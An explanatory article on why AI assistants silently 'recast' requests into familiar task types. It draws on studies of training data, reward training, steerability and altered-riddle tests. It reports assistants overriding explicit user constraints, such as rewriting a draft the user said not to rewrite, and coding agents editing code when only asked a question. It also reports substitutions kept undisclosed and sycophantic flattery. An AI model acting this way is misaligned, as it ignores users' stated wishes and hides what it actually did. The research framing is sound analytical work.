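# How AI Assistants Recast User Requests into Familiar Task Categories

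## What recasting a request means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude take requests in ordinary language and reply with text, code or, increasingly, actions on a computer. Sometimes the reply answers a request the user did not make. In one version of this, called recasting, the assistant answers a more familiar request instead. A recast is silent if the assistant gives the user no sign of the switch.

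Suppose a user has drafted an opinion piece arguing that city buses should be free. She asks an AI assistant which objections the draft fails to answer and says she doesn't want it rewritten. The assistant rewrites the whole piece anyway, with a sharper opening, shorter sentences and a new paragraph about who would pay. The new draft may well be better, but she still doesn't know which objections she missed, unless she compares the versions line by line and works out that money was one of them.

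Three things make this a silent recast. The assistant did a different task (improve this text) from the one the user set (find the holes in this argument). The substitute is in a familiar category, meaning a type of task that is common in training data or that training reliably rewards. And the assistant did not tell the user about the change.

"Silent" means that the reply doesn't mention the switch, though the user may still notice it. This user will notice almost immediately, since she had just ruled out a rewrite. The switch would be harder to notice if the assistant returned a list of weaknesses that all concerned style, such as long sentences, a flat ending, and too many statistics. That is general writing feedback, which users often request, and it looks like an answer to her question. She could go away believing that her argument has no gaps.

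The familiarity condition is much harder to verify than the fact that the assistant did a different task. If a researcher infers what is familiar from what the assistant tends to produce, the claim that assistants drift towards the familiar becomes true by definition. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of familiarity, such as a count of task types in the training data, but most developers don't publish that data.

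### What the conditions rule out

The first distinction is whether the assistant discloses the substitution. Suppose the assistant had opened by explaining that it was providing a rewrite because it found the gaps easier to fix than to list. The user might be irritated, but she would know what she had and could ask again. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes both disclosed and undisclosed substitutions in programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that could produce only text. In one pattern, called funnelling to a different task, a user asks for a picture of a graph and the assistant supplies Python code that would draw one. Where users wanted images or other non-text output, 62.9% of the conversations contained an explicit statement that the assistant couldn't do something, so many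 of these substitutions came with a warning.

Others did not. One user, apparently trying to reset the chat, typed "clear this page" and got instructions for a Python function that clears the output of a coding notebook, though nothing in the conversation suggested a notebook. This comes close to a silent recast, since the chatbot turned a request about the chat window into a coding question. It differs from the bus draft in that the chatbot had no way to clear the page, whereas any current assistant can list objections.

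An assistant can also act without a usable request, whether or not it mentions this. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested this on agents, which are assistants that work through a series of actions. The study replaced the task description with the placeholder "xxxx" and sampled ten responses from each model at each of 400 points in simulated environments. Agents often carried on regardless, sometimes after acknowledging that the task was missing and sometimes without mentioning it. There was no readable request to recast, but the disclosure condition makes the same distinction.

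Misinterpreting a vague request is different from recasting a clear one. If the user had written "can you help with the objections?", a rewrite that dealt with them would have been a sensible interpretation. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions between software developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 26.95% of the episodes the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44.10% of those the developer had left out something that mattered. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that scrolls forever, which is hard to call a recast.

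This excuse doesn't apply when the user has said "don't rewrite it". The nearest label in the coding study is "default-driven override", for cases where an agent follows its usual practice instead of an explicit constraint, as when it adds extra checks to a script that the developer had asked to keep minimal. Tang and colleagues assign this cause to 2.44% of episodes. That figure is uncertain because two human annotators agreed on the cause of only 65% of a sample, and a leftover label for failing to follow a clear instruction covers another 36.49% of episodes, which may include more overrides of this kind. Tang and colleagues also describe a pattern that looks even more like the bus draft, in which agents treated a discussion question or a request for an explanation as permission to change the code.

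Refusals and plain errors don't count as recasting. Suppose a user asks which objections her political piece leaves unanswered. If the assistant replies that it can't comment on political writing, it has done no task, and the user knows she has nothing. If it lists unanswered objections but includes traffic congestion, which her third paragraph covers, it has attempted the right task and done it badly.

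The assistant might also flatter the user by replying that her draft answers every serious objection and is ready to send. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a model's habit of going along with what the user already believes, mistaken or not. A sycophantic assistant still addresses the user's question but distorts the answer to please her. Recasting her request as a rewriting task and returning a polished draft might please her too, so the two failures could share a cause.

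Jo and colleagues mainly discuss a problem more closely related to recasting. They argue that people often come to an assistant before they know what they want, and that the assistant treats the prompt as a complete statement of intent anyway, for example by writing a whole essay for someone who is still deciding what to argue. The problem there is that the assistant does what the prompt asked, whereas the user with the bus draft had already decided what she wanted and said so.

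Existing labels for failed conversations don't isolate recasting. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) distinguishes misinterpretation, expectation mismatch (plausible output that doesn't match how the user assumed the work would go), unsolicited action, refusal and technical failure, among others. The rewritten draft could fit any of the first three. None of the definitions covers whether the substitute was a familiar task or whether the assistant disclosed the substitution, so these labels can't be used to count silent recasts.

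### How developers build an assistant, and where categories come in

An assistant starts as a program that predicts text. Developers feed it an enormous amount of writing and repeatedly adjust it so that it gives a higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this process for a family of models whose every stage and dataset is public. Those models learned from up to 5.9 trillion words and fragments at this stage. After this stage, a model can continue a document. Given the bus draft and the question, it might continue with an answer, a second question, or an angry reader's comment.

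Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. The reward model then scored the assistant's answers, and training pushed the assistant towards answers that scored well.

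Newer recipes vary the later steps, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) briefly defines two variants. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, with no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as whether the final number matches the known solution. The word "preference" can mislead, since no person compared the answers for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step. The chosen answer came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model.

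Developers introduce request types through their choices, starting with the training data, although none of these steps includes an instruction to the model to sort requests by type. The InstructGPT contractors sorted a set of user prompts into ten uses. Generating text made up 45.6%, rewriting 6.6%, "other" 3.5%, and closed question answering, which covers questions about a supplied text, 2.6%. The bus question probably belongs in that last group, which is about one-twentieth the size of generating and rewriting combined. Ouyang and colleagues also told contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

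The proportions in Olmo 3 are different but no more favorable to requests like the bus question. Of the 2.27 million example answers for the smaller reasoning model, about 72% are mathematics (with some other science) or coding, and under 4% use prompts from WildChat, a large public collection of real chatbot conversations. Ettinger and colleagues also sorted their examples by topic, using OpenAI's list of topics for ChatGPT queries, and removed or reduced topics such as requests for images and bare greetings. Each round of filtering removed 1% of the data or less.

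Some category lists are very short. *SPARD* (2026) describes a training set of 5,760 real prompts in four types: creative writing, text transformation, code generation and knowledge questions. A question about the gaps in a draft doesn't clearly fit any of them. The closest is arguably text transformation, which would also include a request for a rewrite.

Grading in Olmo 3's reinforcement stage also depends on the type of request, because each domain has its own grader. A program compares mathematical answers with a reference, test cases check code, and functions check whether a reply meets constraints that software can verify. For general chat, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. The bus question would go to this last grader, whose instructions mention the user's explicit constraints. A rewrite should therefore lose marks, though how many depends on the judging model.

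Scores may also be higher for some types than for others. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that a reward model rated the multi-turn conversations in two public training sets as mostly excellent, particularly those involving information seeking, mathematics and, in one of the two sets, coding. Those conversations may simply have been better.

Developers also choose which version of a model to keep, largely by test scores. The Olmo 3 test suite covers mathematics, reasoning, coding, instruction following, knowledge, safety and general chat, the last with a single benchmark. Test scores also guided the choice of training data. Ettinger and colleagues trained trial models with one kind of data added at a time, and kept part of every dataset because nearly all of them helped on some test. These scores can't show whether data improves a skill that no test covers, although the team also tried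 out candidate models by hand with informal questions.

Finally, a product can sort requests as they arrive. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a router, a component that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and any explicit intent in the prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed they were talking to a single model. A router doesn't change the request itself, so it could contribute to recasting only indirectly, by sending an unusual question to a model that handles it less well.

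All of this shows that developers think in task categories, but not that the model processes requests that way. The labels in a table of training data help developers keep track of the data, and an assistant trained on an uneven mix of tasks could still answer the bus question well.

### Four questions

The claim that assistants silently recast requests can be split into four empirical questions: how often it happens, if at all; whether training causes it; whether users notice; and what users lose as a result.

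The claims that recasting occurs, that training causes it, that users notice it, and that it harms them each need a different kind of study. To show that recasting occurs, a researcher needs a record of what the user wanted that doesn't depend on the assistant's reply, such as a prompt written so that only one answer fits. To show that training causes it, a researcher has to compare models before and after training, or change the training data and compare the results. Evidence that users notice would come from what they do next, though they may notice without showing it. Harm to users could be lost time, lost trust, or a worse decision.

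Most studies measure only one of these. Tang and colleagues have good data on consequences. In 90.50% of their episodes, the developer spent extra effort or lost trust, but the software was not damaged. However, they find episodes by looking for pushback, so they count only failures that somebody noticed. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, study failures that this method misses, including a "silent mismatch" in which the assistant serves the wrong goal and neither side remarks on it, but they can't determine from conversation logs alone whether training was responsible. Jo and colleagues argue that users might not notice because of what they call false satisfaction, in which the answer removes the immediate friction and feels like progress. They don't measure how often this happens.

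A low number of complaints is hard to interpret. If few users complain about getting a rewrite when they asked for a list of objections, assistants may rarely make that substitution, or users may rarely notice it or bother to report it.

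## Why training could favour the familiar reading

An uneven mix of training tasks could lead an assistant to answer the wrong request, but only if the mix influenced the assistant more than the user's words did. This tendency could develop while the model learns to predict text, or later, when post-training rewards some answers over others.

### The prompt as evidence

A program that predicts text does better if it identifies the kind of text it is continuing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) builds a theory on this. When a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although the prompt contains no instruction to give nationalities. In the theory, the prompt is evidence about a hidden variable, here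 the pattern in biographies that links a name to a nationality, and the model weighs that evidence against how common each pattern was in training.

For a request with two possible readings, this is Bayes' rule in odds form:

odds after the prompt = odds in training × how much likelier the wording is under one reading than under the other

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in the training text who shared a draft, as the user with the bus draft did, wanted a rewrite 20 times as often as a list of gaps. If she typed "can you help with the objections?", and that wording was twice as likely from someone who wanted the gaps, a rewrite would still be 10 times as likely and so a sensible guess. But her actual wording rules out a rewrite, and might be 1,000 times as likely from someone who wanted the gaps. That would make the list of gaps 50 times as likely as a rewrite. A model that weighs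 evidence this way recasts vague requests but rarely recasts clear ones.

Examples in a prompt help a great deal. Xie and colleagues prove that as the number of examples grows, the model identifies the correct task however rare it was in training, as long as each example carries enough information to distinguish the tasks. Most people who write to an assistant don't supply examples, so how common a task was in training matters more. The proof also assumes that the model has already encountered the intended task. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) makes a similar assumption, that examples reveal a task the model has already learned. A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the result as efficient on familiar families of tasks but dependent on the assumptions built into the training mixture.

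All of this is theory about idealised text predictors. Xie and colleagues tested their theory on small models and an artificial dataset, with prompts made of examples, so their results don't show how a commercial assistant interprets a user's sentence.

### What reward training adds

Post-training shifts these odds. In a common version, the developer rewards good answers and penalises the model for moving away from the base model, the one it started from. The ideal outcome of that arrangement has a known form, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use in their analysis:

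new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly training favours higher reward. When β is small, the model stays close to its starting point. Because the reward is in an exponent, a modest difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability.

This applies to recasting if we group all possible answers by the reading they adopt. Suppose every answer that takes the familiar reading earns 0.5 more reward than every answer that takes the unusual one, and β is 4. Training then multiplies the odds of the familiar reading by exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4. If the base model takes the familiar reading in 70% of its answers, the trained model takes it in about 95%. If the user's wording is clear enough to lower the base model's share to 20%, the trained model still takes the familiar reading in about 65%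 of its answers.

| Reward gap in favour of the familiar reading (β = 4) | Its share, from base odds of 70 to 30 | Its share, from base odds of 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 24% | 3% |
| 0 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 78% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 65% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual method of turning comparisons into rewards, a gap of 0.5 means that graders prefer the familiar answer in only about 62 comparisons out of 100. A β of 4 is below the usual range. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose values that correspond to a β between 10 and 100. At a β of 10, if the base model found two answers equally likely and graders split 80–20 between them, the trained model would give the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Amplifying a majority can be useful, though. Raters disagreed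 37% of the time in the preference data used in the paper, and much of that disagreement may have been noise that a developer would want to remove.

The example depends mainly on graders rewarding the familiar reading more. If they instead penalise it by the same amount, the figures are those in the first row, and training makes recasting rarer than in the base model. Graders who notice the words "don't rewrite it" would presumably penalise the familiar reading.

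The example also assumes that the gap is the same for vague and clear requests, and that training reaches the ideal outcome for each prompt separately. Real training adjusts one shared set of weights, so a habit that graders reward on vague prompts, where it is usually right, could spill over to clear prompts, where it is wrong. The formula does not account for this spillover. If graders score clear requests properly, it is the main way reward training could still make the assistant recast them more often.

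Equal rewards may not keep two readings in balance. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse reward training in an idealised setting where the model picks among outcomes. Suppose 60% of its answers are good on the familiar reading, 20% are good on the unusual reading, and 20% are poor. Good answers receive a reward of 1 and poor answers 0, so the average is 0.8 and both kinds of good answer exceed it by 0.2. The training update towards each kind is this advantage times its current share, which gives 0.12 for the familiar reading and 0.04 for the unusual one. The familiar reading's lead therefore grows, even though no grader preferred it. This drift slows as the poor answers disappear, and a penalty for departing from the base model counteracts it.

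### Where a reward gap could come from

InstructGPT's prompt data from 2022 is a historical example of uneven practice. OpenAI sorted the prompts into ten use categories: generation, rewriting, open question answering, closed question answering, brainstorming, chat, summarising, classification, extraction and "other". Prompts for generation and rewriting far outnumbered those for closed question answering, where the bus question would probably belong.

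But a difference in prompt counts doesn't establish a difference in reward, because contractors ranked responses to the same prompt, ranking rewrites for a rewriting prompt, for example. The imbalance would matter only if it affected the reward model. That model learned mostly from comparisons between pieces of generated text, so it might score responses to rare kinds of request on general qualities such as fluency and completeness, and a polished rewrite would do well on those. The category shares can't confirm this conjecture.

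Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Verbalized Sampling* that human annotators systematically favour familiar text. They call this typicality bias and attribute it to well-established findings in cognitive psychology. According to the summary by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, annotators tended to favour answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers were matched on correctness. The preference therefore isn't just a side effect of familiar answers being right more often.

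However, typical text and a familiar task are different things. If "likelier" means likelier given the prompt, typicality bias strengthens whichever reading is already more probable under the base model. Suppose the bias adds a bonus to the reward equal to a tenth of the logarithm of an answer's base probability. If each reading has just one answer and β is 4, the familiar reading's share rises from 70% to about 77% when the request is vague. When the user's wording has already cut that share to 20%, the same bonus cuts it further, to about 13%. This kind of bias would make assistants recast vague requests more and clear ones less. It would make them recast clear requests more only if graders liked text that is familiar in general, regardless of the prompt.

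Hurried grading might favour the familiar reading. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that they judge an answer with both strengths and weaknesses on whichever dimension stands out. In a rewrite of the bus draft, the better prose might stand out more than the missing objections. But an instruction not to rewrite also stands out, so hurried annotators might instead mark the rewrite down.

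Many graders are now language models, as in Olmo 3's general chat training. Earlier work cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself found that post-training made models' own writing more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges. It therefore found little sign of a loop in which training makes models more predictable and those models then reward predictability even more as judges.

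*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, known as "Elias/lighthouse", to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. A test of recasting needs this kind of independent measure of familiarity. But users who asked for a story did get one, so the pattern is a default in content rather than a change of task.

Training a model to imitate examples does not necessarily exaggerate an imbalance in them. Skobelev and colleagues trained four language models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, in three of the four models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers. With enough human examples, all four models came close to the human level. They also cite a study in which reward training reduced variety in summaries but made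 no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following. So models don't inevitably collapse onto one kind of answer, and a reward gap is a more likely cause than an uneven set of examples.

### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues tested what happens when a user explicitly asks for the thing that training disfavoured. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. For each of six pairs of values, such as individualism and collectivism, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of 12 training runs per model. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on example answers and also tried two methods based on preferences. They held back about half of the questions,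 including all those on work and family, for testing.

They then measured three things. The default is the side that the model picks when the prompt favours neither. Steerability is the share of questions on which the model follows an instruction toward either side. To pass a question it has to get both directions right, so a model that always picks the trained side scores zero. Recognition is the share on which it can tell which answer expresses each side, without having to endorse it. The results for Llama-3.1, trained on example answers, were stark:

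| Llama-3.1 on questions held out of training | Before training | After training toward one side | After further training on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions toward either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first row shows what Dierking and colleagues call default collapse, which is unsurprising because every training example pointed the same way. The loss of steerability is the more important result. The instructions told the model to follow a stated principle even if this conflicted with what it would otherwise recommend. After training, it failed to follow them on nearly every question where they went against the direction of training. Steerability fell to 27% after just 48 training steps. The loss was as severe on work and family questions, which were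 absent from the training data, so the effect wasn't limited to memorised questions. Recasting clear requests would require this kind of spillover.

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits, or because it can tell and gives the other one anyway. In most steering failures, the model also failed to recognise which answer fit. Training the collapsed model only on recognition questions restored steerability to 95%, while its default mostly stayed the same. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability, partly because the two kinds of prompt are worded alike. On a second dataset of political survey questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If the link between recognition and steerability holds for recasting, it would help explain why assistants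 don't report that they have recast a request, because an assistant that can't tell a rewrite from an answer to the user's question wouldn't notice the mismatch.

The losses were much smaller when the models answered in their own words, as assistants usually do. A language model scored how far each free-text answer went in the requested direction, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. For instructions against the trained side, Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so the average answer still leaned the way the prompt asked. At one checkpoint, the model picked the trained side on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction, but could still argue for the other side in prose. Using the drop from 88% to 0.9% to predict the behaviour of chat assistants would therefore greatly overestimate how much they recast requests.

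Training pressure had mixed effects. When a learned reward model replaced example answers, Llama picked the trained side on 52% of questions at a β of 5 and mostly on more than 90% once β reached 50, which fits the formula. In free text, however, the models trained with the weakest pressure were among the least steerable. Steerability fell as training got longer, not as β rose, which the formula doesn't predict. GPT-4.1 mini, trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, picked the trained side almost every time at every β tested, but its steerability was above 80% at the lowest β and below 25% at the highest. So a model can have a very strong default and still follow instructions to depart from it.

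When 75% of the training preferences favoured one side, the default under the strongest pressure was as lopsided as when all of them did. Even a 55–45 split produced the majority's answer on 70% of questions. Each setting was run only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Teaching a model to resist false claims

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) produced something closer to recasting while trying to fix a different fault. They had found that language models accept false claims about local customs. One scenario is a birthday party in Indonesia, where hosts usually set a present aside to open later. The prompt states that people there open presents immediately, and asks what the host should do. When prompts contained false claims like this, advice from Llama, Gemma and Qwen models matched the real custom in only 17.6%, 16.2% and 42.9%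 of answers, respectively.

The researchers trained the models on examples that included corrections of such claims. Advice that matched the real custom, despite a false claim, rose to between 85% and 93%, even for countries left out of training. They then checked whether the models still respected a genuine request. In these prompts nobody misdescribes a custom. Instead, someone in the scene asks for an exception, such as a host who asks a guest to keep their shoes on. The considerate answer is to do as the host asks. Arif and colleagues measured how often each model recommended that, on 500 prompts:

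| Model | Before training | After training on corrections | After adding request examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 25.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 36.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 84.1% | 21.0% | Not tested |

The corrections, rather than additional training in general, seem to be responsible. A version of Llama trained on the same scenarios without false claims still respected 71.9% of the requests. Measurements inside the models suggest why. Arif and colleagues erased the stated custom from a model's internal processing and measured how much its preference between answers changed. Erasing a false claim made much less difference after training on corrections than before, so the models were giving that part of the prompt less weight. They may have learned to discount anything there that departs from custom, including a sincere wish.

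The repair added 4,491 prompts with genuine requests to Llama's training. Llama then respected every request in the test, and 99% of its answers also noted that the usual custom differs. Its resistance to false claims fell by about three points when the prompt named the country, and from 80.4% to 66.6% when it didn't. The requests in training and testing had the same recognisable form and all were sincere, so the perfect score may not carry over to requests worded differently or to false claims that look like requests.

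This resembles recasting because the model was told plainly what someone wanted but gave the answer that training had rewarded in similar-looking cases. The difference is that the host, not the user, wanted the shoes kept on. The user only asked what the guest should do, so a model that recommends following the custom answers that question badly but doesn't replace it with another. The experiment also can't show whether the models disregarded the host's wish silently, because the scoring didn't record whether they acknowledged it.

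### From values to task categories

Both experiments concern values or customs, and neither varied the task. The idea that a lopsided mix of task types would have the same effect is an inference.

Some evidence for this comes from two studies, cited by Dierking and colleagues, that go beyond values. Sorensen and colleagues observed that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad suite of tasks. Goyal and colleagues found that when information in the prompt contradicted memorised facts, models relied on the prompt more early in instruction training, then less as training continued. This suggests that some post-training helps a model attend to the prompt, but more of it can undo the gain.

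There are also good reasons to doubt the inference. Dierking and colleagues rewarded one side on every question, or at least most, whereas no developer rewards rewriting on every prompt. Even in the InstructGPT data, where closed questions were rare, good answers to them still ranked above bad ones. Graders also have no ground for marking down either side of a value question, since both are reasonable answers, but a careful grader can see that a rewrite is a mistake when the user has ruled one out. And much post-training discourages recasting by rewarding models for following instructions, as in the Olmo 3 stage that checks replies against explicit constraints.

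Narrow training can also make a model defer too much to the prompt. When Arif and colleagues trained Llama only on ordinary questions about customs, the share of its answers that resisted false claims fell from about 17% to about 6%. With a different set of examples, the same model and method produced too little deference. The result depended on which conflicts between prompt and habit the training data contained, and how the example answers resolved them. If the same holds for task categories, the number of rewriting examples would matter less than whether any examples show a user who shares a draft and wants something other than a rewrite.

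Researchers could test that prediction by training several copies of one base model on a fixed set of drafts, varying the share of rewriting requests while keeping the total amount of training the same. Some copies would also train on a few hundred drafts whose owners ask for missing objections and rule out a rewrite. The test would use free text and new drafts, and would measure how each copy handles a vague request, whether it follows a clear one, whether it can identify which of two replies does what the user asked, and whether it mentions any switch to a different task. Tests with altered versions of well-known puzzles examine the same conflict in finished models, but they can't isolate its cause because they don't control the training data. If a larger share of rewriting requests changed only the replies to vague requests, the training mix would explain how assistants fill in what users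 leave out, but not why an assistant rewrites a draft after the user has told it not to.

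## Tests with altered versions of well-known problems

Famous riddles are useful for testing recasting because researchers already know the familiar answer. One riddle asks how a cowboy could arrive on Friday, spend three days in town and still leave on Friday. The stock answer is that Friday is the name of his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, it needs no trick answer, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that relies on the resemblance to the famous riddle, rather than on the words in the prompt, may still answer that Friday is the horse.

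The two versions form a minimal pair, two nearly identical prompts that call for different answers. Auditors can also use such pairs to test finished assistants. If a model solves the famous version but fails the altered one, the topic, length and phrasing can't explain the failure, because both versions share them.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built 30 pairs of this kind. They gave all 60 items to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also had 100 adults each answer six of the items on paper. The models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while the adults scored 50.5% and 80.5%.

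| Model | Genuine riddles it could recite almost word for word | Correct on genuine riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
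| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

Another language model labelled each answer as literal or inventive, and a human coder checked 240 of the labels. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% were inventive. This means that in about 45% of attempts at an altered riddle, the model answered wrongly as if the question contained a trick. People's mistakes were less one-sided, with 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles coming from taking the question literally.

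"Inventive" covers any trick, including one the model has just made up, so these labels don't show how often a model gave the stock answer. The memorisation check comes closer to measuring that. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of answering correctly were 43% higher on the genuine version and 24% lower on the altered one. This is a correlation, but it is hard to explain if the altered riddles were simply confusing.

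The researchers had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but they found that some riddles had several valid answers and accepted those too. In the test's version of the cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. "The horse is called Sunday" counts as correct because a horse of that name could also leave on a Monday. The study's best-known example therefore produces few of its errors. The gap between genuine and altered riddles appeared under both scoring rules.

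The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because Fascendini and colleagues dropped the responses of participants who already knew a riddle. They were therefore comparing people new to the riddles with models that could recite up to 43% of them. People who know the original cowboy riddle well might also answer "the horse" to the altered version. The human scores are good evidence that people can find the answers to the altered questions, but they don't show that people resist a familiar answer better than models do.

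According to the paper, none of the nine models used extended reasoning, in which a model writes out lengthy working before it answers, so the results may not hold for assistants that now reason by default. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only ten points, may have reasoned anyway. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test of what models know about Vietnam's administrative reform, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned on at least 79% of items even with reasoning switched off in the request. If it also reasoned about the riddles, its small loss would hint that reasoning helps.

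### Earlier tests with rare tasks

The riddle study measures familiarity by what a model can recite. In an older paper, *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on common and rare versions of the same task. For several tasks, they measured familiarity by estimating how often each version appears in large collections of web text.

The clearest case is the shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 takes no more skill than a shift of 3, so difficulty can't explain the gap. Sorting gave a similar result. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up about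 150 times less often in web text. Ascending and descending order come up about equally often for numbers, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order.

Still, most of the wrong answers printed in the paper are failed attempts at the unfamiliar task, not answers to the familiar one. One prompt asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, which makes 490.2. The familiar version, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiply by 9/5 and add 32), would have given 622.4. GPT-4 answered 457.6, which matches neither. A failed attempt at reverse alphabetical order was mostly in reverse, with a few words out of place.

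A test with Pig Latin is a closer example of recasting. Pig Latin is a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay", but its variants treat words that begin with a vowel differently. When asked to use the variant that turns "in" into "inyay", GPT-4 wrote "inay", the form used in a more common variant.

A year later, the same team tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). o1 scored about equally on the common and rare versions of five tasks. The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 again did better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. When a cipher hid an unlikely sentence, it again did better with the common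 shift. o1 also produced more reasoning text on some rare tasks that it got right. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but used far more reasoning text to do so.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on classic probability paradoxes altered in two ways. When the researchers disguised a problem's wording but kept its structure and answer, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average from nearly perfect. In the standard Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant does better to switch. The researchers changed the problem so that switching is wrong, but several models still recommended it, which is the answer to the original problem. The disguised problems can't reveal this error because the original answer is still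 correct for them.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

A model that reasons at length has more chances to notice an altered condition, but it can also argue itself out of what it noticed. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models often did the latter. Its 164-item test set, ReasoningTrap, contains 84 altered competition mathematics problems and 80 puzzles based on ten classics. In one puzzle, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, so the driver can take an empty one. In the classic version, every space is taken and the attendant has to move all the cars along.

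The researchers compared reasoning models with counterparts that answer more directly. The paper labels the counterparts "base" models, though they are finished assistants and not raw text predictors. To separate missing a condition from overriding it, another model checked whether the first 15 paragraphs of a response contained steps from the correct solution. The main score counts only the responses that passed:

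score = correct responses that passed the check ÷ all responses that passed the check

| Results on the 80 puzzles | Passed the check, direct | Passed the check, reasoning | Score, direct | Score, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 97% | 74% | 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 96% | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 80% | 97% | 66% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 80% | 80% | 66% |
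| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 94% | 70% | 69% |

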